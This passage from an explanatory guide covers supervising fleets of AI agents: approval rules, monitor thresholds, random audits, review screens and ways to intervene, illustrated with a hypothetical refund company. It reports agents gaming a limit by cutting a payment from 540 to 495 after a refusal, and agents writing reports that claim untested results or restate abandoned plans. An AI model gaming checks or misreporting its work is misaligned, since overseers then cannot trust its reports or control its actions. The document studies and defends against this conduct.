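Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, that could do serious harm or that the agent has never taken before. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside the scope of its work.

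IMDA counts payments as irreversible, which is a problem for a company whose agents mostly make payments. If the fleet pays 90% of its claims, approving every payment would take 200 supervisors. The company therefore has to judge how reversible each payment is. It can correct an underpayment by sending the rest, but it may never recover an overpayment.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Treatment |
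|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a policy | Nothing to undo | Small | Record only |
| Pay a common claim up to 500 | Partly | Up to 500 | Monitor and audit |
| Refuse a claim | Yes, if somebody notices | The whole refund | Monitor, and audit more often |
| Pay more than 500 | Partly | Thousands | Approve first |
| Send a refund to a new bank account | Rarely | The whole refund, perhaps to a thief | Approve first |
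| Decide a new type of claim | Unknown | Unknown | Approve first, for a trial period |

Undoing an agent's work is often difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs and finds that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. An AI model made these judgements, with no human check on its consistency, and almost none of the runs changed an outside system. The paper also cites a test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. A refund agent that retries because it never received the bank's reply could pay the same customer twice.

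The company can make some actions easier to undo. If payments leave the bank at six in the evening instead of immediately, a supervisor who reads an alert at three can still cancel the payment. The customer waits a few hours longer, but nobody has to approve each payment.

Approvals for new types of action should expire, or the list of them will only grow. In Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The agent can still request approval for a later command that resembles a permitted one but looks riskier. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no approval rule covers it or no supervisor is available. For example, a refund agent that receives a new kind of claim at night would leave it until morning.

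Every approval rule uses review time. Payments above 500 already reach supervisors as escalations, so they are among the 200. If lowering the limit to 400 sent supervisors another 150 claims a day, they would have ten reviews left for everything else.

Automatic rules can settle many cases before a person sees them. The coding tool Cursor first applies lists of permitted commands and runs some commands in an isolated environment. An AI classifier judges the actions that need more context and blocks about 4% of those it reviews. The agent receives an explanation and can try something safer, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't show how many harmful actions the classifier let through. Explaining a block can also help an agent get around it. The refund agent that changed 540 to 495 had, in effect, learned from a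 refusal how to get its payment accepted.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve fewer of its actions individually before they run. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

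More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

The figures fit that interpretation, and they are a good reason not to equate fewer approvals with less oversight. But they provide little evidence about the quality of oversight, because Anthropic counted interruptions without measuring how many faults users missed, and many interruptions were unrelated to catching faults. According to Claude's own classification of the reasons, users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or corrections (32%), but another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much,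 and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The trends have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. New users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people can test it before release, whereas a supervisor can't test a refund decision that way.

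At the refund company, interrupting 9% of decisions would mean 1,800 interventions a day, five times what the team can review. The supervisors therefore could not copy the habits of experienced developers, even if those habits worked perfectly.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, which suggests that many companies could have a person approve every such action. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both shares are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement when there was none.

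### Rare faults and false alerts

Most of the fleet's decisions go ahead without approval, so the company needs an AI monitor to pick out those worth reading. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 decisions each day are seriously wrong, a base rate of 0.1%, and that the agents escalate none of them. The monitor scores every decision, and the company can set it to be sensitive or strict.

On the sensitive setting, the monitor has 90% recall, so it flags 18 of the 20 serious faults. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also raises about 400 false alerts a day from the other 19,980 decisions. The strict setting has 70% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

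| Per day | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults flagged | 18 | 14 |
| Other decisions flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Total alerts | 418 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 12% |
| Serious faults not flagged | 2 | 6 |
| Alerts the team can read | 160 | 114 |
| Serious faults in those alerts | About 7 | 14 |
| Reviews left | 0 | 46 |

The sensitive monitor flags more faults than the stricter one, but supervisors using it would find only half as many. They have time to review 160 of its 418 alerts, and if they pick these at random, they will see about seven of the 18 real ones. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would do much better, but this amounts to using a stricter setting.

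The strict monitor's alerts are worth reviewing even though 88% of them are false. Reviewers who read them find a serious fault about once every eight reviews, compared with once in 1,000 for decisions chosen at random. Most of the alerts are false mainly because serious faults are rare. If 200 decisions a day were seriously wrong instead of 20, the same monitor would raise 239 alerts, and 59% would be real.

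A second check can remove some false alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a second check, which needs more computing, only on what the first one flagged. The refund company could have another AI model read the sensitive monitor's 418 alerts. If that model kept 14 of the 18 real alerts and a quarter of the false ones, the supervisors would receive 114 alerts, the same number as on the strict setting.

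The second check helps most when it uses evidence that the first one lacked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Zanolini of payment-approval monitors whose main weakness was that they shared sources of evidence. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. For the refund fleet, comparing each payment with the premium in the policy database would probably help more than asking a second model to read the same letter.

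### Setting a threshold from costs

A monitor's threshold is the score above which it raises an alert. The company can set it by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review might prevent:

raise an alert if: chance of a serious fault × loss a review would prevent > cost of a review

A four-minute review costs 3 if a supervisor's time costs 45 an hour. If catching a serious fault saves 300 on average, a review is worth its cost when the chance of such a fault is above 1% (3 ÷ 300). If reviewers recognise only 90% of the faults they see, the expected saving per serious fault reviewed falls to 270 and the threshold rises to 1.1%.

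The loss assigned to an error should depend on the case. A 0.5% chance of wrongly refusing a claim for 4,000 has an expected loss of 20, so it is worth a review. A 5% chance of wrongly paying 40 has an expected loss of 2 and is not. A monitor that ranked cases by probability alone would put these two in the wrong order.

The calculation needs probabilities, but a monitor's scores may not be probabilities. If supervisors check 200 past decisions that scored about 0.9 and find serious faults in 30, a score of 0.9 means a 15% chance of a serious fault. The team should repeat this check after each update to the monitor.

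Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one would give the company 304 more alerts and four more real faults. Each extra fault would take 76 reviews to find, which would cost 228 and save 300. Hiring more supervisors to do these reviews would therefore pay for itself, but the company would need three or four of them. With the present team, the strict setting finds more faults.

### How much review buys how much reliability

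Agents can also help decide which cases need review by stating how confident they are. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Their method, READY, sends an answer to a clinician if the agent's stated confidence is below a threshold. For each of 16 systems, they used half the cases to choose the threshold that sent the fewest answers to clinicians while exceeding a reliability target by at least five percentage points. They then tested that threshold on the other half.

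Reviewers had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's, although the two systems were almost equally accurate. Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong, so fewer of its correct answers went to review.

Both systems ended up well above the 76% target. Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 72.5% alone to an estimated 85.6% with review, at about 2.3 reviews per 100 cases for each percentage point gained. GPT-5.4 required about 3.9 reviews per 100 cases for each point. These ratios are rough because the accuracy figures come from one half of the cases and the reliability figures from the other.

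It is risky to assume that a threshold chosen on past cases will keep working. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds for a range of reliability targets and tested them on new cases. Only 46% passed without the five-point margin, compared with 95% with it. A threshold could pass only if the lower bound of the confidence interval for the system's reliability was above the target. GLM-5.2, for example, failed because its lower bound was 72.5%, although its estimated reliability was 76.2% with review of only 10.9% of cases.

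Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that a clinician would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. One system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would have failed if the true figure were 88%. The assumption also limits what review can achieve. Even at an 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. A refund company concerned about serious faults in one decision out of 1,000 needs far better performance than this, and far more test cases to demonstrate it.

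### Alarm limits from process plants

The refund team can read 114 alerts a day if they arrive steadily, but it can't keep up if a faulty prompt produces 1,000 in an hour. Oil refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with such bursts. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

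Floods of alarms have hidden serious faults. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the hours before the explosion, alarms came every two or three seconds, and several operators missed the liquid building up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, warns that in an emergency, operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list.

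These limits are too generous for supervisors of agents. An operator can acknowledge an alarm in seconds, but a refund alert takes four minutes to read, so one supervisor can read two or three in ten minutes. A team should work out its own limit from how long its reviews take and decide in advance what to do when alerts exceed it.

Process plants' lessons about the sources of alarms apply more directly. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. After a review, the company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%. The refund team can likewise count alerts by the rule that triggered them. If one rule triggered 900 of the 1,000 alerts, a supervisor can read 30 of those, find the common cause and deal with the rest together.

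IChemE's definition of an alarm includes the useful test that it signals a problem requiring the operator to act. If supervisors have closed the last 200 alerts from a rule without changing anything, its alerts belong on a chart instead of in their queue.

### What alerts cannot show

Reading alerts shows supervisors how many are real, but not how many faults the monitor missed. On the strict setting, supervisors find 14 serious faults a day, and they would find the same 14 whether the monitor missed six others or 600. If the agents developed a new fault that the monitor didn't recognise, the number of alerts would stay the same. The number might even fall if the monitor got worse, and supervisors could mistake that for progress.

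Retraining the monitor on the supervisors' verdicts can make this worse, because the verdicts cover only cases the monitor flagged. Its accuracy improves on familiar cases, but the verdicts contain no information about the cases it misses.

Monitoring almost all traffic doesn't solve the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with one of its most powerful models and sending more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. These figures show how much the monitor reads and how fast people follow up, but not the monitor's recall. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, which may behave differently from the rest.

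OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, and other cases too. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure recall either, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and they may miss the same subtle faults as the monitor. For example, a refund monitor could flag every decision that customers complain about and still miss every overpayment.

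Recall is also hard to estimate from a small number of cases. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had flagged all ten, its recall on such cases could still be as low as 74%, because a monitor with 74% recall would flag all ten about one time in twenty.

### Random audits and the rule of three

The supervisors can learn what the monitor misses only by reading decisions that nothing flagged. With the strict setting, they have 46 reviews a day left for a random audit. They already read every alert and escalation, so they can draw the 46 from the other 19,700 or so decisions. Computer networks rely on similar sampling. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of recording one data packet in every 1,000.

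Suppose the audit finds no serious faults. That doesn't prove there are none, but it limits how common they can be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p, which gives the "rule of three":

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of clean cases

"Highest plausible" here means with 95% confidence.

| To show that the rate is below | Clean cases needed | Working days at 46 a day |
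|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 300 | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 65 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 652 |

After 65 working days, or about three months, the company could say that fewer than 0.1% of the unread decisions were seriously wrong. But 0.1% of the 19,700 unread decisions each day is about 20. Since alerts find 14 a day, the monitor's recall could still be as low as 41% (14 ÷ 34).

If the monitor misses six serious faults a day, as on the strict setting, there is a 60% chance that at least one will turn up in the 3,000 cases. After one fault is found, the team needs about 4,750 cases, or 103 working days, to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Discarding the fault and restarting the count would make the result invalid, because the team would eventually reach 3,000 clean cases whatever the true rate.

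The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they catch only 80%, the company needs 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000. Seeded cases are one way to measure that share. The agents must also stay the same while the company collects the cases. If the company changes their prompt every month, it will collect only about 970 cases per version, enough to show a rate below about 0.3%. Similarly, if reviewers approve the first 50 decisions on a new type of claim and find them all correct, this shows only that the error rate is probably below 6%.

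Random audits are a poor way to find individual faults. At six missed faults a day, 46 audits a day would find one about every 71 working days. If the supervisors lowered the monitor's threshold slightly and read 46 more alerts a day instead, they would find at least one serious fault every two days. Some managers will therefore want to cut the audits.

Random samples protect against large faults that the monitor can't detect. If a new prompt caused 200 serious faults a day and the monitor flagged none of them, the alerts would look normal, but the random audit would have a 90% chance of finding at least one fault within a week.

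### Stratified sampling

The team can get more from the same 46 daily audits by dividing decisions into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number at random from each. In a five-day week, 230 audits would be enough to check each of the 200 agents once, but with simple random sampling from the whole fleet, about 63 agents will get no audit. Supervisors can prevent this by taking the agents in rotation and drawing one random decision from each.

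However, one case a week isn't enough to judge an agent, so the audit can't replace the charts of individual agents. If an agent wrongly pays ten out of every hundred claims, the audit would take ten weeks on average to find one of those errors.

Strata are also useful when some decisions carry more risk. The fleet refuses about 2,000 claims a day, and these can do more harm than payments below 500 because there is no upper limit on the amount refused. Suppose four of the six serious faults that the monitor misses are refusals. A simple random sample of 46 decisions would include about five refusals, and the team would find a serious fault about every 71 working days. If the team audited 30 refusals and 16 payments instead, it would find one about every 16 working days.

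The team then has to weight the results, or the extra refusals will distort the fleet's error rate. For each stratum, it multiplies the share of audited cases with a fault by the number of decisions in the stratum:

faults a day = sum over strata of (decisions a day × faults found ÷ cases audited)

Suppose the supervisors find faults of any size in 12 of 600 refusals and four of 320 payments over 20 days. The estimated number of faults a day is 2,000 × 12 ÷ 600 + 17,700 × 4 ÷ 320 = 40 + 221 = 261, about 1.3% of decisions. Dividing the 16 faults by the 920 cases would give 1.7%.

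Auditing more refusals leaves fewer reviews for payments. At 16 payment reviews a day, collecting 3,000 clean payments would take about nine months. Every stratum needs some audits, even one considered safe, because otherwise nobody would notice if it stopped being safe. New agent versions and new types of claim should get extra audits in their first weeks.

### Keeping the audits on busy days

On an ordinary day, the supervisors review 200 escalations, 114 alerts and 46 random cases. If a storm raises escalations to 250, they have 110 reviews left, too few to cover the 114 alerts. Random reviews are more useful during a storm, because it brings unfamiliar claims and the monitor is more likely to miss something. They are also the easiest to drop, because no customer is waiting for them and nothing visibly goes wrong when they stop.

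It would be better to reserve time for the 46 audits and read only the 64 alerts with the highest expected loss. The team should record how many alerts it left unread, so that the company can estimate the losses from the shortage and judge whether it happens often enough to justify another supervisor. Rushing through all 410 cases would cut each review from four minutes to three and a half, and reviewers grow less careful when most of what they read is fine.

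## Designing the screens and the means of intervening

The refund company's supervisors have charts, alerts and random audits, but they still need screens that let them see the decisions behind a chart and controls that let them act on those decisions. There is little research on either. The most useful experiment showed that people can feel surer with a better screen and still miss just as many errors.

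### Four levels of screen

A workable layout has four levels, each one click below the last.

| Level | The supervisor's question | Show | Leave off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet overview | Is anything unusual happening, and is the data complete? | A few indicators with their limits, trace coverage, the oldest unanswered escalation, recent version changes | Completion rate, a single health score, rankings of agents |
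| Ranked exceptions | What should I look at next? | Groups of related alerts, with cases, agents, expected loss and deadline | One row per case, alerts that need no action |
| One agent's history | When did this start, and what changed then? | Indicators over several weeks, with changes of version, tool and permission marked on the same axis | Full text of every run |
| One decision | Was this right? | The claim, the amount owed, the amount paid, rule checks, tool results, assumptions, missing information | The agent's own summary as the main text |

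The overview should take less than a minute to read. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sketches an untested overview for thousands of agents, with charts of the agents' states and how often people intervene. Like the override rate, a count of interventions can fall simply because nobody is looking. The design also lets a user click on a chart and ask a language model to explain the trend. This is convenient, but it adds another unchecked summary between the supervisor and the traces, so each explanation should link to the runs it is based on.

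Jarmak gives an example of why completion rates don't belong on the overview. In an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks, one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. A tile showing "100% completed" would have been accurate but would have hidden the failures.

Grouping alerts on the exceptions screen matters as much as ranking them, because 30 of the day's 114 may share one cause. A deadline column shows which payments a supervisor can still cancel.

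The decision screen is the hardest to design. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that reviewers wanted a quick overview with easy access to the details. They also wanted to see the assumptions the agent had made, and what it had looked for and failed to find. A log of actions contains neither in a usable form. For a refund, the screen might show that the agent assumed the cancellation date was the date on the letter, and that it found no record of earlier payments.

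### One alert from overview to action

Suppose the refund company had these screens on 12 May, when agent 117 paid a customer 495 instead of 540 to stay under its limit. Suppose also that the bank sent out payments at six in the evening.

At 2 p.m., one indicator on the overview is far outside its limits. Since midnight, agents have issued 31 refunds smaller than the amount they calculated, compared with the usual two a day. Coverage is normal, so a logging fault probably isn't the cause. The supervisor opens the exceptions screen.

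| Exception | Cases | Agents | Expected loss | Act before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid less than calculated, after a refusal | 31 | 9, all on version 3.2 | 1,395 | 18:00 |
| Refused a claim without looking up the policy | 4 | 4 | 960 | 20:00, when letters go out |
| No signal from agent 62 | Unknown | 1 | Unknown | Now |

Thirty-one underpayments averaging 45 each give an expected loss of 1,395. Four refused claims worth 9,600 in total, with a 10% chance that the refusals are wrong, give an expected loss of 960. A silent agent has no expected loss to rank by, so it needs a fixed place on the screen, or it will end up at the bottom of the list. In this example, a colleague handles the silent agent.

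The supervisor opens the first row and picks agent 117. Its history shows five such payments since it moved to version 3.2 and none in the month before. She opens claim 48213 and sees, one above the other, a calculated refund of 540, a refused payment of 540 and a completed payment of 495. Three more cases from other agents follow the same pattern. The four reviews have taken 16 minutes, while reading all 31 cases would have taken over two hours.

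She holds all the payments in the group. Nobody outside the company will notice if the correct ones go out that evening. She then requires approval for any second payment attempt after a refusal. Reviewing about 45 such attempts a day will take as much time as the whole random audit, so this requirement can only be temporary. Meanwhile, the developers have to change the prompt so that agents escalate claims above the limit.

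The exceptions screen should keep the row open until the indicator returns to about two a day. It should also record who held the payments and who lifted the restriction. The company did not have these screens, and learned of the problem on 21 May, when the customer complained.

### What clearer traces did for reviewers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web for a user. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. They began by watching 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

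Users working with the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six of those, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The traces were long and repetitive, and people who had looked away found it hard to start following them again.

The researchers next compared three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used each design to judge three answers, two of which were wrong. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification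 and six and a half with the other designs. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

People who accepted wrong answers most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly. For example, "look up policy, calculate refund, pay refund" is a good process, but it also describes the run that paid 495 instead of 540.

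For the final experiment, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement was marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and reviewers could click through to the supporting text or screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
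| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new interface, participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that the two extra correct judgements were sound answers that people no longer rejected. With either interface, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. The new interface helped them find errors faster but, in this sample, they found no more errors, and those who missed them felt more certain.

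Twelve participants are too few to estimate the size of any of these effects precisely. The confidence interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the one for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which a supervisor with four minutes per claim would not do. Redoing the task may have reduced the difference between the two conditions.

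The misplaced confidence may have arisen because the researchers marked the requirements by hand from the agent's account. A requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it had not. A refund screen can avoid this by computing its ticks from tool results. "Customer received the full refund" should turn green only if the refund recorded in the payment system equals the amount owed, whatever the agent wrote.

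In the comparison of summaries, people liked the full Magentic-UI trace least but ranked it best for checking an answer. Anyone testing a new screen should therefore count the errors reviewers catch instead of relying on which screen they prefer.

### Watching several agents at once

Reviewing a finished run is different from keeping track of agents that are still working. Developers have done most of this so far. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described in July and August 2025 how they oversee coding agents. They put effort into limiting the agent beforehand, planning with it and reviewing its output, but rarely watched it work.

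When the 17 participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did check on a running agent, they relied on rough cues such as an unusually long run or too many turns of conversation. After the run, they skimmed the changes, treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. The researchers see these habits as necessary adaptations because agents produce more output than anyone can read. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants delegated small tasks, where skipping live monitoring is less risky than on long ones.

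Run time is easy to measure and belongs in the refund company's alerts, but the cues would not have caught the underpayment. The run took 41 seconds, had a sensible plan and ended with a payment that passed its rule check.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 14 developers how they run several coding agents at once. Running three at once was most common. The developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took longer than expected, and they were most likely to miss the questions and errors. Some came back to a window to find the agent had been waiting for an answer.

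The tool ParallelPilot helps a developer divide work among agents, logs each agent's session and shows every task as a card on a dashboard. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question, with a button that opens the agent's terminal. Each card has three layers of record behind it: a one-line status, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the raw log.

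Sixteen developers tried ParallelPilot on small programming projects. Each worked for 20 minutes with it and 20 without, and had six tasks to finish each time.

| Average per developer | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

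Participants' sense of control did not improve significantly, nor did their sense of having redirected the agents successfully. They also did not have to review or merge any code, which is the slowest part of supervision. The 63% gain in speed therefore shows that people can keep more agents busy, but not whether they would notice a bad result. The gain may also be due more to the planning tool than to the dashboard, since participants got both together. Given these limits, it is a little worrying that participants felt comfortable supervising more agents.

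The blinking card would not work with 200 agents. With 200 escalations in an eight-hour day, a card would start blinking about every two and a half minutes, and the supervisors would soon stop noticing. A queue sorted by deadline serves the same purpose as the card. The button that opens the agent's own record directly from the question is worth copying at any scale.

### What agents leave out of their reports

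An agent usually ends a run with a summary of its work, which is a natural choice for the top of the decision screen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tested how much such summaries contain by comparing the agent's stated plan, tool-call log and final report in each of 5,851 real sessions with coding agents.

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Many omissions are unavoidable, since a summary that mentioned everything would duplicate the log. More troubling, the share of actions left out was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a supervisor can't use a sparse report as a warning sign of poor work.

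Reports also tended to resemble the plan when the agent had departed from it. Agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average. When they kept to the plan, the order of actions in the report matched the log at least as well as it matched the plan. The further they strayed, the more the report resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain few claims, and it doesn't explain why this happens. Still, comparing a report with the plan is a weak check, and weakest when the agent has departed from it.

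Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another said it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no command to send them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking every claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marking outcomes that have no such action. On the refund screen, "customer refunded in full" would need a link to a payment and to a calculation that gives the same amount.

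Using another AI model to check claims against the log is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 of the harder claims by hand. The model accepted 66 of those claims, and the human coder accepted 36. The researchers left the model's verdicts out of their conclusions.

### How well monitors recover unreported choices

A monitor might do better if it looked for choices that the user should check, instead of grading the report. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for this, AgentMonBench, with 100 examples in each of three parts:

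- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a task description, and the monitor has to spot what the software does that the description no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they make five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass its existing tests.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision behind the objection.

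FeedbackTrace studies the problem closest to a supervisor's. Sun and colleagues gave eight models the plain record, then the same record organized as an "evidence graph". The graph connects the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply, with links to the source text. A fixed program builds it without relying on an AI model's judgement. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Match with the decision at issue, plain → graph | Found a correct piece of evidence, plain → graph |
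|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 → 0.49 | 55% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 48% → 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 55% → 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 51% → 57% |

Two other AI models scored the match from 0 to 1. The graph usually helped, but even the best monitors pointed to none of the right evidence in about four sessions out of ten. Averaged over three models, the share of sessions with at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third. The graph recovered about 11 points of that loss.

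Sun and colleagues also added the graph to a coding agent's review process in five research tasks. In one, the agent's connection tests had passed only because they reused stored responses. The agent told the user that it had never tested the live connection when it used the graph-based review, but did not mention the problem without it. The tasks were chosen as examples, so they illustrate how the method works but can't show how often it would help.

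Such a monitor would give the refund company useful alerts, but it would not be a good reason to stop reading decisions. The company could easily copy the graph's basic layout without using a model. A decision screen could show the customer's request, the agent's actions and the agent's reply side by side, so that reviewers would immediately see the gap between 540 and 495.

### Six ways to intervene

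A supervisor who finds a problem needs options between doing nothing and shutting down the fleet. The table lists six steps, from mildest to strongest.

| Step | What it costs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for evidence | A few minutes | One odd decision, with no harm about to happen |
| Correct a result or an instruction | A fresh review of whatever changed | A fault that the supervisor understands |
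| Narrow permissions | More escalations, slower service | Repeated faults with one tool or type of claim |
| Require approval | Four minutes per action | Costly faults whose cause is still unknown |
| Pause | Claims wait or move to other agents | Harm that continues faster than people can review it |
| Roll back | Hours of work, and some harm remains | A fault that began with a known change, or harm already done |

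**Asking** the agent a question produces another self-report, with all the weaknesses of the first. It helps to ask something that can be checked in the trace, such as "Which payment shows that the customer received 540?", rather than "Are you sure this is right?", which encourages the agent to offer reassurance.

Correcting a single claim is simple, but steering an agent mid-task often fails. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent given new directions did not get back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Some also reread all the code after each fix, because the agent might have altered something else. A refund run takes less than a minute, so the supervisor will nearly always be correcting a result or a prompt. A changed prompt affects every later claim, so the team should run its probe tasks before using it.

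Narrowing an agent's permissions works only if the agent can't get round the restriction. Jarmak discusses an incident in which an agent had access to both a database and the data needed to restore it, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. If agents must not make a second payment attempt, the payment system has to refuse it.

**Requiring approval** for an agent that pays 90 claims a day would take 90 approvals, which is one supervisor's entire day. Pausing the same agent takes almost no staff time, because its 100 daily claims can go to the other 199 agents, which each get about one extra claim every two days. A pause is therefore often the less time-consuming choice for a single misbehaving agent, although it sounds more drastic. Pausing is harder when many agents share the fault. Pausing the 60 agents on version 3.2 would move 6,000 claims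 a day to the other 140, or about 43 more each. Pausing the whole fleet would leave 20,000 claims a day to four people who can decide 360 in total.

Pausing needs a clear definition. Cheng and colleagues distinguish suspending an agent from aborting its task, and want rules on who may do either. The company also has to decide what happens to half-finished claims. Jarmak describes a standard protection against double payments when an agent resumes. Each payment gets an identifier before it is sent, and every retry reuses that identifier so that the bank can recognize the repeat.

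A pause button also has to take effect in the systems the agent acts on. Jarmak contrasts an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, with a gate that blocks the action. The difference matters because people do ignore advice. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite a monitor's warning.

An agent may also keep working because it never received the order to stop. One remedy that Jarmak describes is to number each grant of authority. When the supervisor pauses agent 117, the payment system moves from 8 to 9 for that agent's work. It then refuses any request that still carries an 8, whether the agent ignored the order or never received it.

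**Rolling back** involves three separate jobs: restoring the old version, restoring the agent's memory and undoing what the agent did. A team can restore the old version in minutes and still have 31 underpaid customers. Restoring an earlier state also doesn't remove the cause of the problem, as OpenAI found when its agents rebuilt a message board that a repair had wiped. Before restarting anything, the supervisor should be able to say what has changed. Backups need to be stored where the agent can't write to them.

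Returning an agent to normal operation deserves as much care as stopping it. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority step by step within one type of action, without treating success at that type as evidence that the agent can be trusted with another. Agent 117 might first pay refunds below 200 without approval, then below 500. A month of flawless small refunds would not justify letting it change customers' bank details. Cheng and colleagues add that a person should approve and document each increase in authority.

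### When the agent does not wait for the answer

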